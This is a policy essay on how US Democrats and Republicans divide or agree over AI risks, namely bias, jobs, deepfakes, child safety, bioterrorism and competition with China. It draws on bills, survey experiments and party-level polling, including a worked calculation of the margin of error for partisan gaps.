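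The edits have been slow. In July 2026, NIST's page on the framework's core functions still listed "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" as a priority for organizations in managing AI risks. As of August 2026, NIST still described the new version as in progress.

### Job losses, unions and growth

In principle, job losses are more like bioterrorism than bias is, because no politician favours unemployment. But the parties divided over the remedy. Biden's order aimed to limit the replacement of workers, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Cantwell praised its support for them. Democrats also have close ties to labour unions, which prefer to bargain over new technology before employers adopt it. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, for example, ended with contract limits on the studios' use of AI.

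Republicans generally heard a case for more regulation, which they expected to eliminate jobs. Cruz compared the fear of AI with earlier panics over cars, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines, and argued that each had eventually created new work. He warned against imposing new legal duties on "job-creating businesses", especially startups. This is the older Republican argument that growth protects workers better than regulation does, and it fits the Trump administration's promotion of AI as a source of economic strength.

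Some Republicans disagree with the administration about AI. Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator who had heard Amodei's warning about biological weapons in 2023, joined Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in November 2025 to introduce the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The department would publish quarterly figures on layoffs, retraining and hiring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) contrasted the two senators' concern with the administration's enthusiasm for AI.

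The sponsors argued for the bill differently. In Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Warner called for good data to show which jobs were disappearing and where new ones were emerging. Hawley was gloomier, saying in his office's *Hawley, Warner to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Revealing Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) that AI was "already replacing American workers" and citing experts who thought unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years. Amodei had forecast unemployment in that range earlier the same year.

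Like the Markey–Budd bills on biological weapons, the Hawley–Warner bill would measure a problem without doing anything about it. It would require more of companies, which would have to file reports, but it would not limit layoffs or pay for retraining. In March 2026 a group of senators, including Warner, asked the government to add questions about AI to its existing surveys of workers and employers, according to Mark Warner's office (2026). By then the bill was four months old and had not become law. Bipartisan agreement on jobs had gone as far as a co-sponsored bill, the same stage as the first proposals on AI and bioterrorism.

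The older dispute resurfaces when a bill would change who makes the rules. In June 2026 a bipartisan House bill combined audits of the largest AI developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Labour unions and consumer advocates were among those who objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

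### Where the parties cross the line

The parties' agreement about weapons was not complete, and Cruz scorned those warnings along with other concerns about AI. In his 2023 statement he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering about AI building a weapon of mass destruction", and at the July 2024 session he said the existential dangers were all theoretical. According to the opening statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he thought AI companies were exaggerating the danger of their products to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Romney, also a Republican senator, drew the opposite conclusion from the same warnings.

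Conservatives also worry about biased AI. A researcher who tested chatbots reported in City Journal, a conservative magazine, that they were more likely to use terms favoured by Democratic lawmakers and to propose left-leaning policies. The researcher added that this was not necessarily deliberate, since the models learn from material on the internet. The *America First AI Agenda*, from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, mentions "anti-conservative bias" in the same sentence as chatbots that give pornography to children.

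Both administrations also used the government's power as a customer. Biden told agencies to stop using AI that harmed the public, and Trump told them not to buy AI with an ideological slant. Trump's policy was open to the Republicans' own objection, since officials would now have to judge whether a chatbot was truthful and neutral. A Brookings analysis (2025) called the policy a threat to free speech. The libertarian Cato Institute had advised the administration to oppose bias imposed by government and to leave companies' experiments alone.

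The parties agreed on deepfakes once the question moved away from politics. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove them on request. Sixteen senators had co-sponsored the bill by July 2024. The House passed it in April 2025 by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it that May. Neither the Markey–Budd bills nor the Romney group's bill came close to becoming a binding rule on companies, as this one did. The victims of such images are easy to identify, and officials do not have to decide whether a political claim is true.

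Child safety works in a similar way and, besides bioterrorism, has become the main AI issue on which the parties work together. On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by Cruz, considered five bills to protect children online. Its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* gives the results.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
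| Kids Online Safety Act | Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) | Safeguards on platforms that minors use | Voice vote |
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz and Curtis (R), Schatz and Schiff (D) | Parental consent for teenagers' chatbot accounts; help for suicidal users | Voice vote |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Markey (D) | No chatbot advertising to minors; limits on remembering their conversations | Voice vote |
| Children's AI Toy Safety Act | Duckworth (D), Murkowski (R) | A study and an action plan | Voice vote |
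| SCREEN Act | Lee, Banks and Curtis (R) | Age checks on pornography sites | 15–13, on party lines |

Several people from the biological weapons debate also appear here. Blumenthal led the 2023 hearing where Amodei testified, and Schiff, now a senator, spoke in favor of the 2002 bioterrorism act. Budd, Markey's partner on the weapons bills, amended Markey's privacy bill in committee. The chatbot bill's supporters range from the America First Policy Institute to the American Federation of Teachers, a union, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

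Agreement on protecting children online has limits. Cruz thought parents should be able to let a chatbot remember a child's conversations for longer, such as for language lessons, while Cantwell saw a risk in unlimited memory, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. A Cato researcher told the same outlet that the Kids Online Safety Act was "a dangerous assault on free speech". An earlier version of that act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 and then stalled in the House. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential, a legal obligation on platforms to prevent harm, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. Some Democrats must have supported the package, because the votes in favour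 outnumbered the Republicans in the House.

In *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, called the August session a missed opportunity because the bills protected only users under 18 and did nothing about discrimination at any age. The coalition cited its own poll, in which 75% of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate, and described support as strong across the parties. If so, politicians are more divided over bias than voters are, though an advocacy group's poll question may favour the answer the group hopes for.

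Bias was still the widest division in late 2026. No Republican had joined Markey's civil rights bill when he reintroduced it the previous December, and the administration was treating the Democrats' remedy for bias as the problem. Misinformation divided the parties almost as much where it involved political speech. They had moved somewhat closer on job losses, as members of both wanted better figures, but they still hadn't agreed how to respond to what the figures might show.

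### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics believe that focusing on future catastrophes leads people to neglect the problems AI causes now. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the editors of Nature, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A committee of the UK House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Some critics add that AI companies benefit, because talk about hypothetical systems draws attention away from the products they sell now.

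Cruz also thought that companies gained from the alarm, but he expected it to bring regulation that would protect them from competitors. The critics on the other side expect it to help companies escape regulation of what they already do. Either could be right about a particular company, but neither argument shows that the danger isn't real.

Talk of catastrophe could distract from AI's immediate harms by changing what the public worries about. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

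In each experiment, some participants saw no headlines, and the rest saw five with short introductory texts. One group read only about AI as a threat to human existence, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

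The headlines about existential risks made people more worried about those risks. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, and a smaller rise in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

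In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such effect, with a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few striking results were to be expected by chance. The headlines seem to have had no consistent distracting effect, though a small one remains possible.

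The experiments have other limits. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by ideology and gender but were not random samples of the public. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas voters hear warnings for years. The existential headlines followed a narrative that Hoes and Gilardi define around AI escaping human control, so their results do not show how people would respond to stories about terrorists. Respondents could also rate every danger highly without having to set priorities, as a Senate committee must when it chooses which bills to take up.

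This last point matters most for Congress. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the effect on institutions an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. University of Zurich researchers Hoes and Gilardi themselves concluded that the debate should not be "either-or", but their recommendation concerns public discussion and does not show how legislators spend their time.

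Public worry does not explain Congress's interest in weapons well either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argued that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They found that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. Politicians therefore agreed about a danger they could discuss together more easily, even though other dangers may have moved voters more.

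The Romney framework gives some support to critics who call catastrophe a distraction, since it left out bias and disinformation. But Cruz had opposed new rules on both in 2023 for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Removing biological weapons from the agenda would not have won his vote for a civil rights bill. The July 2024 committee session looks more like a trade, because the same bill would have authorized an institute to test AI models and barred agencies from recommending equity assessments. However, the senator who wrote that ban found the talk of catastrophe absurd, so distraction can hardly explain his proposal.

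## Competition with China as a reason to act and a reason to wait

Cruz mocked warnings about AI weapons, but he had worried about Chinese AI for years before ChatGPT. At a 2016 hearing he said that letting China or Russia lead in AI "could also have grave implications for national security", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Politicians in both parties now talk this way. Supporters of AI safeguards can use the rivalry to appeal to colleagues who distrust talk of catastrophe. Opponents also use it, because a rule that slows American companies might help Chinese ones.

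### How China enters the case for safeguards

Supporters connect China to biological weapons in three ways. A hostile government might use AI to develop such weapons. Someone might steal an American model, or download an openly released one, and spread that ability to others. Safeguards might also protect the American lead in AI and biotechnology.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) emphasized the danger from a hostile government. Congress created it in the defence bill for fiscal year 2022 as an independent body in the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Its chair was Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who had worked with Cantwell on the AI Safety Institute bill, and its members included Alex Padilla, a California Democrat. In NSCEB's *Charting the Future of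 Biotechnology* (2025), the commissioners wrote that they had "every reason to believe" the Chinese Communist Party would turn biotechnology into a weapon. They asked what would happen to global security if an adversary engineered pathogens and used them against Americans.

Engineered disease was one danger among many in a wider contest for industrial and military power. Most of their examples were about other dangers, including genetic surveillance of the Uyghurs, enhanced soldiers, and an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which China withholds a cancer drug.

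The usual argument about uplift also applies poorly to a government like China's, which already employs skilled virologists. A chatbot that teaches beginners standard laboratory methods would add little to what those virologists know. AI might still help them design a pathogen they could not have designed alone, but safeguards on American chatbots would not stop a state that trains its own models.

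*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) avoids this difficulty by proposing different policies for rival powers and terrorists. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

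*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the great powers will deter one another, because a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would risk having its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. For terrorists and small "pariah states" it proposes nonproliferation, which means denying them the chips and models they would need. Its third aim is competitiveness, which includes making advanced chips at home and adopting AI in the armed forces.

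On this account China is both a rival to deter and a possible partner, because "all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists". Hendrycks and his co-authors also treat loss of control as a threat to every state. Their comparison with nuclear deterrence is open to doubt, because governments can detect a missile launch but would have to guess when a rival's AI project had become dangerous enough to attack. The paper recommends clear warnings between states and openness about data centres, both of which would require rivals to cooperate.

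Theft and open release matter because both give other people a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards. The Romney group's December 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have had the government's cybersecurity agency set standards for protecting weights. It also counted open release as deployment, so a developer would have had to test a large model and notify the new review office before publishing its weights.

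The office could have blocked a model if its developer had not done enough to reduce the weapons and cyber risks. The developer could then have asked for a second review and appealed to the commerce secretary. The office would have judged the danger by how much more a person could do with the model than without any model of that class.

The bill also specified the framework's customer checks. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to record who their foreign customers were, who ultimately owned them and where they would use the product, and to report deals that might threaten national security. These checks could expose either a terrorist group behind a shell company or a Chinese firm evading export controls. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want governments to track chips, companies to guard model weights, and AI developers to block malicious users, much as some DNA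 sellers refuse orders for known pathogens.

Chinese models weaken the case for relying on such measures. Leading Chinese models perform about as well as Western ones on tests of biological abilities that could be misused, but have less effective safeguards, according to an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Chinese developers also release more of their models openly. The Romney group's definition covered any sufficiently large model available in the United States, which seems to include foreign ones. But an American office could hardly make a company in Beijing withhold its weights, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

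Presenting safeguards as a way to protect the American lead avoids some of the resistance to regulation. The Romney group's bill stated that the government should address extreme risks and also ensure that American companies can "maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". Protecting model weights serves both aims because it keeps them from criminals and competitors. A release review of up to 90 days is harder to reconcile with maintaining that advantage, and the bill did not rank the two aims.

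Young made a similar case for biotechnology at a Capitol Hill event, where he said, "Biosecurity can accelerate the next century of American innovation." The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the event in *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology*.

In August 2025 Axios described four bills that Young was preparing from the commission's recommendations:

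- With Padilla, he wanted to give researchers access to high-quality biological data for training AI models.
- A second bill would have the government catalogue the genomes of plants, animals and microbes on federal land, starting with the national parks.
- The Cloud LAB Act, with the New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim, would build a network of laboratories where scientists could run experiments remotely with the help of robots.
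- The last would set safety and security measures for biotechnology research. The commission had recommended a new body in the Commerce Department to evaluate safety and fund safer designs.

Three of the four would expand what people can do with biology, and only one is mainly about making that work safer. NTI, which supports the commission's safety proposals, warns that cloud laboratories could help turn a dangerous digital design into a physical experiment. The commission wanted at least $15 billion for biotechnology over five years, and NTI suggested reserving 1 to 2% of it ($150 million to $300 million) for biosafety and biosecurity.

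### How the same rivalry becomes a case against rules

Opponents of regulation argue that it would delay American developers but not Chinese ones, so China would catch up and gain the military and economic benefits of leading. In September 2026, after the largest American developers had endorsed slowing down, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, made this argument against a pause in AI development. He told reporters that "we will lose our edge to China" if Congress imposed a moratorium, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He added that the companies could regulate themselves.

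In March he had told technology leaders that America would win the AI race if the government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry acted as a patriotic partner, according to a transcript from Speaker Johnson's office (2026).

Johnson supported some safeguards. In the March speech he asked companies to accept "some minor constraints relative to competitors in foreign countries". In September he said that AI needed independent auditors and that developers should be open about their work. His argument is stronger against a moratorium, which would stop development, than against an audit, which a company can undergo while it keeps working. The Romney group's bill falls between the two, since it would have let a company train a model but might have delayed its sale.

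The objection is also weaker if the lead is large, because a short delay does little harm when the nearest competitor is far behind. Amodei drew a different lesson from the same rivalry and proposed slowing AI development and adding safety measures, according to Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* lists him, along with Cruz, among those who want to preserve the American advantage and shut China out of the gains. Someone who holds both views can argue that restricting China would give American companies time to be careful. Johnson doubted that the companies agreed on what the safeguards should be.

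Politicians have used the race to support many other policies. Roll Call reported that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House energy committee, cited it while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Kentucky Republican, cited it in support of coal. When the Trump administration released its AI framework in March 2026, House Republican leaders said that Congress must act to "beat China in the global AI race", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). Johnson wanted a single national framework to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". So the race can also be a reason to pass a law, if that law would remove other rules.

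Democrats used competition with China to criticize the administration. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of giving up American advantages by allowing the export of some less advanced AI chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people invoked it to "unlock" policies that deserved to be judged on their merits. Even some Republicans had tired of hearing that America must win. Blake Moore of Utah worried in January 2026 that members kept repeating it without having a strategy.

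### Why measures against Chinese companies advance more easily

Congress has gone further in restricting Chinese companies than in regulating American AI developers. In December 2025 it enacted a defence bill that included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which tells the Treasury Department to restrict American investment in certain technologies in China and other countries of concern. The bill also included the BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal agencies' dealings with Chinese biotechnology companies that the government considers a threat, and with contractors that rely on them. The House had passed an earlier version of the BIOSECURE Act in September 2024 by 306 votes to 81, and the commission had recommended a similar ban.

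More proposals followed in 2026. Roll Call reported on a bill about tracking chips, and Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers one on copying AI models. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”* (Bergeson, 2026) describes the investment bill, and *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (Bergeson, 2026) describes the defence strategy.

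| Proposal | Support | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location bill | Members of both parties | Require some AI chips to include a way to verify where they are | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 |
| Penalties for copying AI models | Huizenga (R) | Identify Chinese and Russian groups that improperly copy American models, and consider sanctions | Draft in April 2026 |
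| Biotech Investment National Security Act | Ricketts (R), Slotkin (D) | Add drug and biological product development to the sectors under the COINS Act | Introduced in August 2026 |
| Biotech Defense Act | Biggs (R) | Require a Pentagon strategy on adversaries' biotechnology, including biological agents | Introduced in October 2026 |

One explanation is that these measures name a foreign opponent and place much of the burden on companies with no voters in the United States. The Romney group's bill would have placed that burden on American AI developers. The $15 billion proposed by the biotechnology commission would also have helped American companies in its own industry grow.

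Some of the burden would still fall on Americans. NSCEB cited a 2024 trade-group survey in which 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese firms for at least part of their manufacturing. It accepted that avoiding state-run Chinese suppliers might mean paying more. The Ricketts–Slotkin bill would put licensing deals with certain Chinese partners under Treasury review, which could inconvenience American drug companies looking for new medicines. Congress was therefore willing to burden an organized industry, at least when it could present the burden as a defence against China.

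Procedure also favours measures aimed at China. The Treasury and Commerce Departments already review investments and exports, so Congress can add a sector to an existing list, as the Ricketts–Slotkin bill would, whereas the Romney group had to design a new office and a new kind of review. Measures about a military rival also fit naturally into the annual defence bill, to which Young and his Democratic partners had filed their data and cloud laboratory proposals as amendments. Members can also support such measures without deciding how much a chatbot would help a terrorist.

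This last advantage also makes the measures weak evidence of agreement on bioterrorism. Screening investments in Chinese drug companies would not stop someone in Ohio from ordering dangerous DNA. The Biggs bill comes closer to addressing that threat because it covers the development of biological agents, but it concerns foreign governments and calls only for a strategy. NTI found that Congress had acted on more than half of the commission's 49 recommendations, while American DNA sellers still had no enforceable federal standard for checking their orders.

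Policymakers also do not fully agree about exports. In an interview with Roll Call, former State Department official Stephan Lang described a tension between trying to stop China from developing advanced technology and trying to make China depend on American technology by selling it. Meeks wanted to restrict sales of the most advanced chips, while the administration had allowed some exports, and both could say they were trying to win the competition with China.

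### Whether to cooperate with China on biological risk

An epidemic that starts in the United States or China can reach the other, and a customer whom an American DNA company turns away might order from a Chinese one. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Its article, published before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, argues in detail for cooperation on DNA screening.

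The article distinguishes cooperation that works only if both sides keep their promises from cooperation in which each side does something it already wants to do. Arms control is the first kind, since a country that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker, but DNA screening could be the second. Each government would require its own companies to check orders and customers, and could publish evidence, such as how many orders its companies screened. The governments would first agree on a minimum standard for which sequences and lengths to check. They would share details of suspicious orders later, if at all.

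ChinaTalk also responds to the fear that screening DNA orders would let Chinese biotechnology companies pull ahead. Ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years, so screening would add little delay. Companies with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily, and the Chinese companies BGI and GenScript belong to an industry group whose members promise to screen. China's leaders also have a reason to act, because they do not want another pandemic to begin there.

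Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, adds that rivals tend to assume the worst about each other and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. If Americans talk about shutting China out of a technology that might end humanity, Chinese leaders might see a threat and reconsider what the United States intends to do with biological weapons. Paxton presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that Chinese leaders have changed their minds.

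Talks with China may have value even without an agreement. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued that discussing AI safety would show Washington more of China's progress and weaknesses. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years of unofficial meetings to discuss the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled biological risk.

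The first argument against cooperation is that such promises have failed before. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a vast secret programme to make them. The treaty has no inspections, and inspectors would struggle anyway, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. As Paxton concedes, watching someone use a biological tool reveals almost nothing about their intent.

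Sceptics have more specific reasons to distrust China. The commission described how China acquires foreign technology legally and illegally, and how its "Military-Civil Fusion" policy uses civilian science to serve the armed forces. Technical information that Americans share to prevent an outbreak might therefore reach a weapons programme. ChinaTalk favours cooperation but says that China tends to hide its biosecurity failures. A safety agreement might also be traded away, and Meeks had already complained that the administration was using export controls as a "bargaining chip" in tariff talks.

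These arguments apply to different activities, so they conflict less than they seem to. If both countries promised to screen DNA orders and China cheated, the United States would still be safer because it had checked its own sellers. But if the two exchanged details of suspicious orders or dangerous sequences, a country that cheated could learn something useful. The commission, which wanted to "slow China down", also recommended developing biosafety and biosecurity standards with other countries, "including China where prudent". Johnson rejected an international regulator but said that Trump and Xi needed to "make commitments to one another".

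The United States and China have moved cautiously. They agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, and at the Washington summit they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's statement gave few details. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the two leaders reached that agreement on major military decisions in Shenzhen in late November, but that neither side explained how it would work. At the same time, the US was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies.

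When ChinaTalk proposed its plan, neither the United States nor China required DNA companies to screen their orders. Each would have to pass a screening rule at home before it had one to show the other.

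## What voters of each party say

Surveys on AI usually mention biological weapons, if at all, in a list with other dangers. A June 2026 question comes close to the bioterrorism framing. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter oversight of advanced AI, told 1,007 likely voters that government experts had been testing leading models before release. The tests covered cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and "other dangerous uses". After reading one argument on each side, 59% supported the tests and 23% opposed them, according to *AI Toplines* (2026).

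Republicans usually like regulation less than Democrats do, but they were more supportive, at 65% to 56%. One likely reason is that the institute described the tests as something the federal government was already doing, and Donald Trump was running that government. The order reversed when voters had to choose between voluntary and compulsory review.

| What the voter supported or agreed with | All | Democrats | Republicans |
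|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for cyber, biological, nuclear and other dangers | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Compulsory rather than voluntary review before release | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Required guardrails rather than no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 84% | 87% | 82% |
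| Export controls to keep AI from adversaries | 64% | 61% | 72% |

Loss of control, the danger that the Romney group left out of its framework, drew the most agreement in both parties. That figure is inflated, though, because voters were asked whether they agreed that the risk was serious and that Congress should address it, without seeing any objection, and people tend to agree with pollsters' statements. The testing question included a warning that government might gain too much influence over companies and slow American AI development, which probably lowered support.

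Still, these results don't suggest that weapons are the most persuasive reason for oversight. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight ways of asking about federal oversight, and the question about national security tests ranked last. The questions differ in too many ways to attribute that ranking to the mention of weapons.

The institute also combined several dangers in single questions. Its guardrails would stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and also stop AI from evading human control, so a voter worried about only one of these would choose the same answer as a voter worried about the other. The question on tests covers four kinds of danger. These polls therefore don't show whether voters fear AI-enabled bioterrorism in particular.

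### Whether a nine-point gap is real

A poll's margin of error describes how far its result might be from the true figure just because of who happened to take part. For a percentage p and a sample of n people, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 50%. The margin that pollsters publish is for the whole sample, so a comparison between two parties needs its own calculation:

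1. For 1,007 people, the formula gives 3.1 points. The institute reports 4.2, about 1.36 times as much, because it weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting counts some people more than others, so the sample behaves like a smaller one.
2. About 350 respondents belonged to each party. The formula gives 5.2 points for a group of that size, or 7.1 after the same increase for weighting.
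3. Both parties' figures may be wrong, so the margin for the gap between them is √(7.1² + 7.1²), or about 10 points.

The nine-point difference on government tests falls just inside that margin. Republicans may well have supported the tests more than Democrats did, but the poll can't rule out equal support. Without the adjustment for weighting, the margin would be a little over 7 points, and the difference would wrongly appear statistically significant.

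Some pollsters publish margins of error by party. AP-NORC (2026), a survey centre run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 1,117 adults that May. Its margins were 5.9 points for 412 Republicans and 5.8 for 486 Democrats, with both groups including independents who lean towards the party. A gap between the two groups would have to exceed about 8 points to be statistically significant.

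Two of the institute's other party differences are slightly more reliable because they exceed their margins of error. On the same question about tests, 28% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans were opposed. The margin for a gap between percentages that low is about 8.5 points, so the ten-point difference is just outside it. The eleven-point gap on export controls also exceeds its margin. But the institute compared the parties on more than a dozen measures, and about one comparison in twenty would look significant by chance even if the parties did not differ.

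These calculations assume a random sample, but the institute recruited people from online panels that anyone can join. In 2023 it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. That is reassuring about the panel, but it doesn't show whether the wording of the questions influenced the answers.

### When voters hear both sides

A voter who has never thought about the subject may need more than one argument for and one against. In July and August 2025, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gave 1,202 adults some background on AI and several competing arguments about each proposal before asking their opinion of it.

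Under the first proposal, programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job, medical coverage or government benefits would have to pass tests before anyone could use them. One test would check for unintended bias by race, gender, religion, age, sexual orientation or nationality. Markey's civil rights bill would require something similar, and no Republican in Congress had joined it. Yet 84% of Republicans in the survey favoured the proposal, as did 81% of Democrats. An argument about AI treating racial minorities, older people and women worse convinced 77% of Republicans.

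Overall, 77% of respondents found the argument about bias convincing, and 69% found the opposing argument convincing, that federal officials would slip their own bias into the tests. At least 46% must therefore have found both convincing. Many people seem to have had no settled view on AI bias, and a campaign could probably sway them. The Maryland survey also recorded little uncertainty, with almost everyone favouring or opposing each proposal, whereas 18% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll were unsure about government tests.

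The proposal included four checks, covering bias, legal compliance, professional standards and data security. Some Republicans may have supported the proposal because of the last three. The Maryland figures therefore have the same weakness as the institute's, and they can't show how much support a bill on bias alone would get.

Voters in the two parties also had similar views on political deepfakes. After hearing arguments about free expression, 83% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats in the Maryland survey wanted to make it illegal for campaigns to use deepfakes in advertisements. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked a simpler question about any AI-generated images or audio in political advertisements. A complete ban had the support of 45% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans, but only 12% in each party wanted no regulation, according to Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*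 (2026).

Local politicians were further apart than voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a study based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, found significantly less support among Republican officials than Democratic ones for bias audits of hiring software, retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI, and AI regulation in general. The comparison with voters is only suggestive, because the survey dates and questions differ, but it fits a pattern in which officeholders disagree about bias and misinformation more than voters do. If so, the bioterrorism framing may help overcome a partisan divide that exists mainly among politicians.

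The Maryland researchers did not ask about biological weapons. Their closest question was about a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported it, even though it would let a United Nations agency inspect American weapons. Senators would surely not vote for such a treaty at those rates, which is a reason to be cautious about the other polling numbers too.

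### General concern and jobs

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. In the survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. The Republican share had fallen by 9 points since 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021.

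In 2026 surveys, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans, at least when pollsters asked how strongly people worried. YouGov measured this in September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026) and asked about the pace of AI development in May (YouGov, 2026). On jobs, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked workers whether they feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and Axios (2026) published a Harris Poll question about careers and wages.

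| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (June 2025) | Anderson and Bishop | 51% | 50% |
| Very concerned about AI (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll | 49% | 28% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (September 2026) | YouGov | 53% | 29% |
| AI development is moving too fast (May 2026) | YouGov | 77% | 68% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll | 78% | 61% |
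| Worried about own job or hours, workers only (February–March 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% |
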